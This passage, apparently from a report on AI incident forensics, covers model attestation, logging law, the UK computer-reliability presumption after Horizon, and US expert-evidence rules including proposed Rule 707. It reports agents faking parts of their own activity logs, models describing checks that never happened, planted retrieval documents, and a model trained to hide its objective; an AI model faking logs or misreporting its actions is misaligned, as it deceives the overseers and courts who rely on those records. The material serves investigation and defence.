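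A retrieval store can be hashed too, but the hash can only show whether the data has changed since it was hashed. Suppose someone plants a false document in the advice firm's store on Monday, the assistant relies on it on Tuesday, and an employee deletes it on Wednesday. A snapshot taken and hashed on Thursday will match its hash, but it won't contain the false document. The problem is worse for an agent's memory, because the agent itself keeps writing to it. Keeping dated versions as the store changes would let an investigator go back to Tuesday's version.

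When a model runs only on its provider's servers, an outside investigator can hash only their own transcripts. They can save the inputs, the outputs, the times and the version name that the service reported. But if the provider changed the model without changing that name, the investigator may spend weeks testing a model that was not involved in the incident. Even an unchanged model may not give the same answer twice, so a different result on a later run would not show that the model had changed.

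### What model version attestation would require

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval store state and surrounding software that produced it. A hash of the weights alone would not be enough. It can show that a file has not changed since the provider saved it in March, but not that the file produced a particular answer in April.

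Suppose the assistant recommends the fraudulent product to a client at 10:14. An attestation for that answer would need to identify the system prompt, the settings for random sampling, the exact version of the retrieval store and the hash of the model's weights. It would also have to tie these to the client's question, the answer and a reliable time. Large services may send different requests to different models, so the attestation has to cover this specific request, not just the service in general.

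The hard part is making the record verifiable by someone who doesn't trust the provider. A provider that signs a statement about which model it used can't easily change the statement later, but the statement may have been wrong from the start. Better evidence would come from a component the provider can't readily falsify, or from an independent party that observes the system as it runs.

Some of the tools needed to show that AI evidence has not changed already exist. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing model files, which lets a recipient check that the weights are the ones the developer published. Some processors support remote attestation, in which the chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded. Apple uses this in Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from its devices. Before a phone sends any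 data to a server, it checks that the server is running a publicly listed version of the software.

This is close to the verification an investigator would want, but Apple built it to protect privacy, and the servers are meant to keep no user data after answering. The phone can check which software handled its request, but an investigator arriving a month later would find no record on the server of what that software did. An attestation system for incidents would have to retain at least hashes of the inputs and outputs. A user who had kept the conversation could then prove it was genuine, and the provider would not have to store everyone's conversations in readable form.

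### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets a legal minimum for the logs at level 5, but only for high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that their operation can be traced, including in situations where they may present a risk. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Companies that deploy the systems must do the same for the logs they control.

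This should help an advice firm or a regulator considerably, because an investigator's first problem is often that nobody kept logs. But six months is short. Arsenal received the images of Wilson's laptop more than two years after it was seized, and traced the attack back to almost two years before the seizure. After a similar delay, an investigator might find that a provider had lawfully deleted every relevant log. The Act also leaves open much of what a log must contain, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that it does not yet define attestation as a forensic mechanism.

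Neither article requires anyone to hash or sign the logs. This matters more with agents than with older software. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Hashing those logs afterwards would have preserved the false entries, much as the police images preserved the letters on Wilson's laptop. Operators can reduce this risk by having a separate system record each action as it happens, on a machine the agent cannot write to, and hash each entry on arrival.

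## Trusting the machine that produced the record

A computer may store a record that a person made, such as an email, or generate a new one, such as an account balance that software calculates from hundreds of sales and payments. If the software has a fault, the balance may have been wrong from the start. A forensic image will preserve the wrong balance perfectly, and every hash will match. To rely on the balance, a court also needs some reason to think that the software calculated it correctly.

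The line between recorded and generated evidence is hard to draw in practice. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the UK government proposed to treat accounting programs and automated fraud detection as generating evidence, and text messages, emails and photographs as merely recorded. It also classed breathalyser readouts and mobile phone extraction reports as recorded, which is odd because a breathalyser calculates an alcohol level from a sensor reading, and an extraction report is forensic software's interpretation of a phone's data. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, suggested a better approach. It would count anything that software produced without direct human perception or input as generated, and apply the most scrutiny to complex probabilistic systems, less to semi-automated ones, and the least to regulated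 devices that follow fixed rules. A breathalyser readout would then count as generated evidence that needs little further proof.

### Section 69 and the presumption that replaced it

English law once required proof that a computer worked properly before a document it produced could be used as evidence of a fact. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the party using the document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement in it was inaccurate because someone had used the computer improperly. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault did not affect the document's accuracy.

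This requirement was less demanding than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. Her familiarity with how the tills operated was sufficient, even though she was not a computer expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. Parliament did so in 1999, and since 2000 courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. The presumption is rebuttable, so if the other side shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the software must prove that it was working.

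### The Horizon prosecutions

The Post Office started to install Horizon, an accounting system now owned by Fujitsu, in 1999, when it had about 17,000 branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of them and were liable for shortfalls. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often brought its own prosecution for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office itself. The Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud, with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the reviews of those cases were still unfinished that summer.

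In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. One is named after Dalmellington, a Scottish village where a clerk tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer to a smaller branch. The screen did not change when the clerk pressed Enter, and each further press recorded the transfer again. Horizon recorded £32,000 instead of £8,000, a false discrepancy of £24,000. In another bug, terminals in the same branch failed to exchange data, so one could miss a transfer that another had already counted. The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

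In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and upheld three, according to *Wednesday 28th April 2021* (2021) in Hansard, the official report of Parliament's debates. The court held that the failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions an affront to its conscience. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

Defendants had little chance of rebutting the presumption. A subpostmaster could see a terminal and a printed balance, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. Solicitors Journal's *reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters had neither the computing nor the forensic accounting skills to find a fault. Even an expert would have had trouble finding a fault in a distant data centre from a branch printout.

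An earlier program, Capture, led to similar prosecutions. It ran from floppy disks on computers that were not networked. According to Hansard, Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords about June Tooby, a Capture user who defended herself in court. He said she argued that the computer was wrong and gave her reasons, but the judge dismissed them out of hand. In March 2026 the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal. The convicted woman had died, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal even though the government had agreed to compensate Capture victims.

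The Post Office used Capture in the 1990s, when section 69 still required proof that the computer was working. That requirement did not prevent the Capture convictions.

### The case for presuming that computers work

Computers are mostly right, as defenders of the presumption point out, but this supports the presumption less than it seems to. Marshall, Christie and colleagues (2021), a group of lawyers and computer scientists, observe that every significant program contains many bugs, each of which produces a wrong result only for a particular combination of inputs. A program can therefore work for years in most branches and fail in one.

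A system's general reliability is also weak evidence that a disputed output is correct, because disputed outputs aren't a random sample. Suppose, to invent a figure, that Horizon got 99.99% of monthly branch accounts right. With 17,000 branches, about 20 of the 204,000 accounts each year would be wrong. But the Post Office investigated branches with unexplained shortfalls, which bugs could cause, so the share of wrong accounts among those that reached court would have been much higher than one in 10,000.

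Ministers of both main parties have argued that requiring proof that computer systems worked would be too burdensome. Nearly every criminal case involves some computer evidence, and proving that each system worked could, as the justice minister Baroness Levitt told the Lords, "bring the criminal courts to a standstill". Her examples, in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), included text messages, GP records and printouts from the driver licensing agency. She is right about those, but her objection is to a rule demanding proof in every case, which few reformers need. Earlier in the same debate, the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron had answered previous ministers who made the same argument, saying that the pervasiveness of computer evidence is also a reason not to exempt it from scrutiny. Other countries are stricter. According to a letter from the minister that Lord Arbuthnot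 described in Hansard, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. Lord Arbuthnot added that their criminal courts still function.

The last and weakest argument for the presumption is that a defendant can rebut it. Marshall recounts in *UK government failings on computer evidence risk more miscarriages of justice* that a previous minister, James Cartlidge, gave this as a reason for not reviewing the presumption. Computer Weekly argues that rebuttal works only if the party with the computer discloses what it knows about faults and the other party can afford to use that information. Neither was true in the Horizon cases. A defendant needs evidence of a fault to shift the burden of proof, and usually needs access to the system to get that evidence.

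### Was disclosure the real problem?

The UK government has replied that the Post Office miscarriages of justice came from deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. This argument has considerable merit. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* (Post Office Scandal), a journalist's account of the reform campaign, notes that nobody seems to have quoted the presumption in any case involving a subpostmaster. The Capture convictions also support the government's argument, and after *Shephard* a Post Office employee could probably have satisfied section 69 by testifying that the branch's system seemed fine.

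But disclosure and the burden of proof are more closely connected than the reply suggests. A prosecutor who must show that a system works has to ask about its faults, and somebody has to answer. The presumption that it works lets the prosecutor avoid asking until the defendant produces evidence to the contrary, which the prosecutor may be holding. The presumption can have this effect even if nobody mentions it in court.

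Marshall and colleagues propose to deal with both problems by splitting disclosure into two stages. The party relying on a computer would first hand over material that a well-run organisation should have ready, such as its list of known errors, audits and record of software changes. Only if these raised a real doubt would the court require more, and the party would then have to show that the known problems could not have affected the evidence. This would take little work in a case about text messages. In a Horizon case, the first stage would have produced a list of bugs. A dishonest party could still withhold the list, but it would have to lie about a specific document that every defence lawyer knew to ask for.

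### Where reform stands

The government's call for evidence ran from January to April 2025. Nothing had come of it by February 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, moved an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, set out in Hansard, that would bring back section 69. Baroness Levitt conceded that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants" but called the amendment too broad. She could see a different case for evidence that is the sole or main basis for a conviction. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

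Her second attempt, on 10 March, was narrower. It would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This answers most of the objection about cost, because an undisputed text message would need no proof. She withdrew this amendment too, after the minister made clear that she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Lord Arbuthnot was prepared to give the minister the benefit of the doubt but, according to Hansard, said that this left the presumption in place.

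According to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. It approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The drafts concern sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, and the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes their purpose as encouraging compliance with existing conditions.

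Those conditions are mainly about people. Section 117 admits business records if, among other things, whoever supplied the information can be supposed to have known it personally. When a machine's output depends on information from a person, section 129 requires proof that the information was accurate. It expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Better compliance would catch false data going into a computer, but the Dalmellington clerk had the right amount of cash and the right figure for it, and the fault was in what Horizon did next.

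The rules made since then do not include the drafts. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June and mostly in force since 5 October, contain nothing on computer evidence and do not amend the part on hearsay. The committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) don't mention the subject either, but they record the committee's agreement, in discussing expert witnesses, that its rules cannot determine admissibility, which is a matter for the common law. The presumption of computer reliability is also common law, so the rules could probably make it easier to challenge computer evidence but not abolish the presumption. Abolishing it would take a decision of the higher courts or an Act of Parliament.

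### The American starting point

US federal courts start from the opposite position. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that describes it and shows that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person provide this evidence in a written certificate instead of in court. It took effect on the same day as Rule 902(14), the rule on hashes, and also requires notice to the other side, but it is used to certify the system that generated the record rather than a copy.

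The party offering the computer record therefore has to produce some evidence, though not much, before the other side has to answer. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that the record is what the party says it is, and the certificate may come from an employee of the company that runs the system. A confident certificate for Horizon might well have met that standard, but it would have given the defendant a named person's description of the system to challenge, which the English presumption does not.

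AI has also raised questions about these rules. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses whether Rule 901(b)(9) should be kept alongside a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to some machine output.

### What an AI system's records would need

The English presumption has no exception for AI systems, and according to Computer Weekly, courts apply it in both civil and criminal cases. A client who sues over an AI agent's unauthorised transaction could be in the same position as a subpostmaster, disputing a company's records without access to the system that made them. Baroness Kidron asked the minister how anyone in that position would make their case. The answer depends on the kind of record, because an agent's action log, a monitoring system's alert and the model's own account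 of what it did can be wrong in different ways.

An action log is the closest parallel to Horizon, because ordinary code writes it and that code can have ordinary bugs. Suppose the assistant at the invented advice firm, which can execute transactions, requests a transfer. The bank replies slowly, so the scaffolding sends the request again. If the logging code writes one entry per request from the model, the log will show one transfer when the bank made two. Anyone relying on the log should be able to say whether an entry means the model requested an action, the software attempted it, or the action succeeded. They should also produce a list of known faults in the logging software, as in the first stage of disclosure that Marshall and colleagues propose.

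An examiner can test much of this by running known actions on a copy of the same software, as Gruber and Hilgert did with OpenClaw. The bank's records are a further check, since a bug in the agent's software is unlikely to have produced a matching error there. The examiner must also establish that the agent could not write to the log. If it could, as with the OpenAI agents that faked parts of their logs, the entries are no more reliable than the agent's own statements.

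A monitoring system's alert is a judgement. Some monitors apply fixed rules, such as flagging any transfer above £10,000, and a court could treat those like simple devices. But many are AI models that read an agent's session and score how suspicious it looks. PROBabLE Futures would put these in its most heavily scrutinised group. The court needs to know how often such a monitor flags innocent sessions, when tested on sessions like the one in dispute, with the same version and the same alert threshold. Asking whether it was "operating properly" is not much use, because even a monitor that is working perfectly will flag some innocent sessions.

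The selection problem from Horizon also applies here. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of sessions in which an agent breaks its rules and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and that one session in 1,000 involves a breach. Out of 100,000 sessions, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so fewer than one alert in ten will be correct. Such an alert is a good reason to read the session but poor evidence on its own. A court hardly needs the alert if the session survives, but if the operator has deleted it, the alert may be the only evidence left, and the monitor's test results then matter a great deal. Those results also matter when a company cites the absence of alerts as proof that nothing happened, because that absence means little unless the court knows how many breaches the monitor misses.

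The model's own statement about what it did is the hardest record to support with any general proof. An agent may finish a task by reporting that it checked the client's instructions before making the transfer, or an investigator may ask it afterwards what it did. In both cases the model generates likely text, which may not be true. A language model can work exactly as its developer built it and still describe a check that never took place, whereas a till that works properly gives the right total. A presumption that the computer was working, even if correct, would therefore give a court no reason to believe the statement. A good record on other questions would not help much either, because a model that is accurate about tax law may still be wrong about its own actions.

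Each claim in the statement needs support from another source. If the agent reports that it read a file, the log should show a tool call that opened the file before the transfer. Claims about why it acted are harder to check, and a model's stated reasoning may not reveal the real causes. The statement is still good evidence that the system produced those words. If the agent told the client that the transfer was safe, that assurance may matter more to the lawsuit than whether the transfer was actually safe.

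The law is badly prepared for these records. Hearsay rules exist because a court can't cross-examine someone who isn't there, but English and American law define hearsay as a statement made by a person. A model is not a person, so its account of an incident falls outside the definition. In England, section 129 applies only as far as the account depends on information that a person supplied. A bystander's second-hand report of the same transfer would have to satisfy the hearsay rules, while the agent's report could be admitted as computer output, and the court would presume that the computer was working.

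## Getting expert findings admitted in court

An expert who wants to tell a jury what an AI agent did must first satisfy the judge, even though the agent's own account of a transfer can reach the same jury with almost no check on whether it is true. Ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw and heard, but experts may give opinions, and jurors can find it hard to tell a well-founded opinion from a confident bad one. For this reason, American judges have screened experts' methods for about a century.

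### From Frye to Rule 702

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted an expert to testify that he had passed an early lie detector test, which measured changes in blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. It said a scientific method must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" before testimony based on it can be admitted. The Frye test spares judges from evaluating the science, but it keeps out a sound new method until specialists accept it. It can also let in a bad method if the "field" consists of people who make their living from it.

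In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and the lower courts rejected their experts under Frye. The Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which date from 1975, had displaced Frye in federal courts. Judges now had to assess for themselves whether an expert's method was valid. The Court suggested five things to consider:

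1. Whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has. For a disk-copying program, this means copying disks whose contents the tester already knows.
2. Whether other specialists have had the chance to find its flaws through peer review and publication.
3. Its known or potential error rate.
4. Whether standards govern how people carry it out.
5. Whether specialists generally accept it, which had been the whole of the Frye test.

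These are guides, so a method can do badly on one and still qualify. The evidence must also fit the question in dispute. The Court's example was that the phases of the moon could help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether somebody was likely to behave irrationally that night. The Court left "shaky but admissible evidence" to be challenged through cross-examination and opposing experts. When the case went back to the appeals court, the judges applied the new test and excluded the families' experts again.

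*Daubert* concerned scientists, and it was unclear whether judges also had to scrutinise people with practical or technical expertise, as many digital examiners would describe themselves. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that judges must screen every kind of expert, using whichever *Daubert* factors suit the subject. It upheld a decision excluding the testimony of an engineer who had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch. He had found fewer than two of the four signs of misuse he looked for and concluded that the tyre was defective. An expert in court has to show "the same level of intellectual rigor" as a practitioner would in ordinary work.

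Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2023, the party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Most of this was already in the rule, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules, explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to consider when deciding how much weight to give the testimony. Suppose an examiner searched only half of a drive and concluded that it held no trace of an intruder. A judge might once have left the other side to point this out in cross-examination, but should now decide first whether searching half the drive was enough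 to support that conclusion.

In its note to the amendment, the committee also warns forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty when their method is subjective. State courts have their own rules, and some, including New York's, still use Frye.

### What happened when lawyers challenged digital examiners

*Gates Rubber v. Bando Chemical* (1996), from the federal court in Colorado, is the best-known early case about copying a computer badly. Gates accused former employees of taking its design software to a competitor, Bando, and then accused Bando of destroying the evidence. Gates sent a technician to copy a computer at Bando's Denver office, but he first installed a file-recovery program on it, which overwrote 7 to 8 percent of the information he could otherwise have recovered. He then copied the computer file by file, which left out the deleted material.

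Bando's expert told the court that the technician should have made an image of the whole drive, and pointed out that he had not obtained the creation dates of some files that had overwritten deleted ones. Those dates mattered because Bando could not have deleted a document in response to the lawsuit if a file from before the lawsuit had overwritten it. The magistrate judge believed Bando's expert, held that Gates should have used "the method which would yield the most complete and accurate results", and refused to award Gates victory by default.

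The dispute in *Gates* was about penalties for destroying evidence, though lawyers often cite the case as a ruling on admissibility. The judge heard both experts and decided which to believe. The case shows that a careless method can ruin an expert's credibility even after the court has admitted the evidence.

Admissibility was at issue in *Williford v. State* (2004). A Texas detective had used EnCase, a commercial program for copying and searching drives, to examine the computer of a man accused of possessing child sexual abuse images. The defence argued that nobody had shown EnCase to be reliable. Texas criminal courts use a test similar to Daubert. It requires a valid theory, a valid technique for applying the theory, and proper use of that technique in the case at hand.

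The appeals court found the detective's testimony sufficient. He had said that examiners worldwide used and generally accepted EnCase, that anyone could buy and test it, that people had tested it, and that its potential error rate was low. He added that several articles discussed such software and that *SC Magazine*, a trade publication, had given EnCase five stars out of five. He had also used it to copy the defendant's drive successfully. His testimony nominally addressed every Daubert factor, but he gave no figure for the error rate, and a trade magazine's star rating is a poor substitute for peer review.

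Two years later, in *Sanders v. State* (2006), another Texas appeals court relied on *Williford* to take judicial notice that EnCase was reliable, meaning it accepted the point without fresh proof. Courts do this to avoid hearing the same evidence about an established technique in every trial. It makes less sense for software such as EnCase, which performs many functions and whose maker keeps releasing new versions. The detective's testimony about copying one drive is weak evidence that a later version interprets a browser's history correctly. The prosecution must still show in each case that the program was used properly, but a defendant who suspects a fault in the program itself starts at a disadvantage.

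Federal courts have sometimes been stricter about who may explain a tool's results. In *United States v. Ganier* (2006), prosecutors wanted a computer specialist's account of forensic software reports to be treated as ordinary factual testimony. The appeals court held that interpreting such reports takes specialised knowledge, so the testimony fell under Rule 702. The judges compared the specialist's work to a doctor interpreting medical tests.

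### Did the methods pass the tests, or did nobody object?

One account of how digital forensics won acceptance gives the credit to its methods:

1. The legal tests measure whether a method is valid.
2. The core methods of digital forensics are valid. An examiner can check a copy against its original with a hash, and computer scientists understand how file systems store data.
3. Examiners showed this to judges, who assessed it.
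4. Judges admitted the evidence because it had passed.

The rival account gives the credit to familiarity:

1. Police forces and companies bought the same few tools, so "everyone uses it" was true early on.
2. Opponents seldom challenged those tools, because they lacked money or experts, or because the real dispute was over who had used the computer.
3. When someone did object, judges took wide use as proof of reliability.
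4. Each ruling then gave the next court a reason not to look.

The first account is right about the methods, as Lyle and colleagues' review for NIST confirmed. Its weak premise is that judges assessed the methods' validity. The review appeared 18 years after *Williford*, so judges were admitting the evidence long before they had a comparable review to rely on. The court in *Williford* relied on one detective's assurances, and the court in *Sanders* relied on the *Williford* decision.

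Research on judges also counts against that premise. In *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 American state trial judges about the Daubert factors. By the researchers' scoring, 82% clearly understood general acceptance and 71% peer review, but only 6% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea behind the testing factor, and 4% error rates. The survey is old, but it covers the years when courts were getting used to digital evidence. A judge who understands only two of the factors will tend to lean on those two, and widely used software does well on general acceptance. In *The Myth of the Reliability Test*, Brandon Garrett and Chris Fabricant (2018) reviewed hundreds of state criminal cases on forensic evidence of all kinds and found that courts had largely neglected the rule's language on reliability.

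Nobody has good figures on how often lawyers challenge digital forensic methods. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges on a related question, whether they had faced a challenge to a photograph, video or recording as an AI fabrication. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that 15 of 931 had. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts one response, which described a Texas case where prosecutors charged somebody based on audiovisual material that an informant had fabricated, perhaps without AI. They later dropped the case, and the docket contains no ruling on authenticity. An absence of challenges is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

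The familiarity account has its own weakness, because opponents may have had good reason not to object. A defence expert with the forensic image can repeat the search, and if the result is the same, challenging the tool wastes money. If so, the tools went unchallenged partly because they worked. *Gates* also shows that a judge can tell a good method from a bad one when each side has a competent expert.

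On balance, the case law and the surveys support the view that judges admitted digital forensic evidence because the methods were familiar. The validity of those methods better explains why judges have rarely had reason to regret it. AI incident investigators can't rely on familiarity, because they have no tool that thousands of examiners use and no earlier rulings to cite. An opponent with a large technology company's budget will object to their evidence, and they would have to show that their methods are valid.

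### Proposed Rule 707 on AI output

Rule 702 governs people who give opinions, and it does not clearly apply when a party offers a computer's conclusion without a witness who can defend it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. A party offering such evidence may have to meet only the low standard for authentication.

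In May 2025 the committee recommended publishing a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The draft would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda for its May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

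Some commenters saw no problem for the rule to solve. One witness searched the case law in January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts hearing packet, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both may be right, because the witness's finding was about generative AI, which doesn't include facial recognition, and many criminal cases never produce a published opinion. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), while the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it.

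Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. The more serious objection was that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm and policy centre, had argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence, and other critics feared that it would invite parties to use AI in place of a human expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". Her argument is stronger, because the draft added a requirement to something parties could already do.

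The committee's redraft of May 2026 made several changes:

- It covers "artificial intelligence" only, with a definition from a 2020 statute: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set.
- The party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
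- The party must give the other side reasonable notice.

Under the draft note accompanying the rule, judges should also ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, unless validation studies show a low error rate and an expert can describe the system's training.

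The note concedes that, under the redraft, a party could still use an expert to satisfy the judge before trial, then show the jury the output without one, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine. It suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume a machine is right. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, an advocacy group concerned with civil litigation rules, asks whether jurors can meaningfully test AI evidence under those conditions.

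The committee decided in May to consult technology experts in the autumn before sending the redraft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee met in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are the subject of a separate draft rule that it also has not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. The parent committee, which must approve any new round of public comment, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

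Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, instead proposes that courts extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit, according to a summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The Advisory Committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because hearsay law relies on cross-examination as its remedy and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. But Bellin's proposal would cover statements that Rule 707 would probably miss, such as an AI agent's report that it checked a client's instructions. A person who said the same thing would be an ordinary witness to a fact, so Rule 702 would not apply and neither would Rule 707.

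Rule 707 therefore overlaps only partly with AI incident investigation. It concerns AI output that a party offers as evidence, such as an automated monitor's finding that an agent's session was malicious. Rule 702 already covers investigators who examine an AI system and testify in person, including those who used an AI tool to sort the logs. If a client offers a chatbot's words only to prove what the chatbot told them, neither rule should apply.

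### How three methods of investigating AI would fare

Suppose a client sues the hypothetical advice firm over its AI assistant's unauthorised transaction. The client's expert has findings from reading the logs, replaying the recorded inputs through the model, and inspecting the model's internal activity (the intermediate calculations between input and output). No federal appeals court has ruled on how to treat the last two kinds of findings, so the assessments here are predictions.

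| Daubert factor | Reading logs | Replaying inputs | Inspecting internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Straightforward: perform known actions and compare the log | Possible: plant a known cause and see whether replay reveals it | Possible in research models; hard to confirm for a real incident |
| Peer review | Long literature on logs, and some on AI agents | Literature on testing models, little on reconstructing incidents | Large research literature, little of it forensic |
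| Error rate | Measurable for a given program and version | Unknown for conclusions about past incidents | Unknown for conclusions about past incidents |
| Standards | Several for digital evidence, none specific to agents | None settled | None settled |
| General acceptance | Yes | As a way to test models | As research |

A judge would very probably admit the log findings. The work is ordinary digital forensics, and the expert can support it with tests like those Gruber and Hilgert ran on OpenClaw. The most likely objection is that the expert has too little data from the incident. If the runtime logs cover one day of an incident that lasted three weeks, the 2023 amendment requires the judge to ask whether one day is enough to support the opinion. It may be enough to show that the agent requested the transfer, but hardly that nobody had tampered with the document store two weeks earlier.

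Replay is closer to the borderline of admissibility. Suppose the expert runs the recorded context 200 times and the assistant requests the transfer in 140 of them. The expert then removes one suspicious document from the context, and the number falls to 3. Anyone with the same model and inputs can repeat this experiment, and a jury can follow it. Variation between runs does not by itself rule the evidence out, since experts in other fields routinely report frequencies. But 140 out of 200 is how often the behaviour occurred under the expert's conditions, not the method's error rate, which would be how often replay points to the wrong cause.

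The opponent's best argument would be that the expert's tests lack "fit", meaning they don't help resolve the facts in dispute. If the provider has updated the model since the incident, the expert has tested a different system, and a judge could reasonably find the results unhelpful. The same problem arises if nobody kept the full context and the expert had to guess part of it. If the expert used the right version and the complete context, a judge would probably admit a narrow opinion, for example that the document made this assistant much more likely to request the transfer. Otherwise, exclusion is more likely. The expert should also set the number of runs and the settings in advance, since no accepted standard specifies them and the other side will ask how many unfavourable runs went unreported.

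A court today would probably exclude findings from the model's internal activity if the expert offered them as proof of why the assistant acted as it did. One technique is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise from the model's internal numbers whether, for example, the model is treating a passage as an instruction. Another is to alter those numbers and see how the output changes. Researchers can test such methods by training a model to have a known property and checking whether investigators find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed. Courts applying Daubert look for this kind of evidence, but the successful teams combined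 several techniques, so the study gives no error rate for internal inspection alone.

A judge could accept all of this research and still exclude the opinion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to reject an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. There is a considerable gap between showing that a probe detects instructions in test sentences and concluding that a hidden instruction caused one transfer in April. The provider may also be the only party able to run the inspection, in which case the opposing expert could not check the result. The draft note to Rule 707 would not bind the judge here, but its questions about independent evaluation and the opponent's access are obvious ones for the judge to ask.

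In a state that uses Frye, the log findings should be admitted easily, replay would depend on whom the judge counted as the relevant field, and internal inspection would have little chance. An expert who has all three would do better to use internal inspection privately to choose which document to remove, then offer the court the replay that tests the effect of removing it.

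## Testing the investigators' tools

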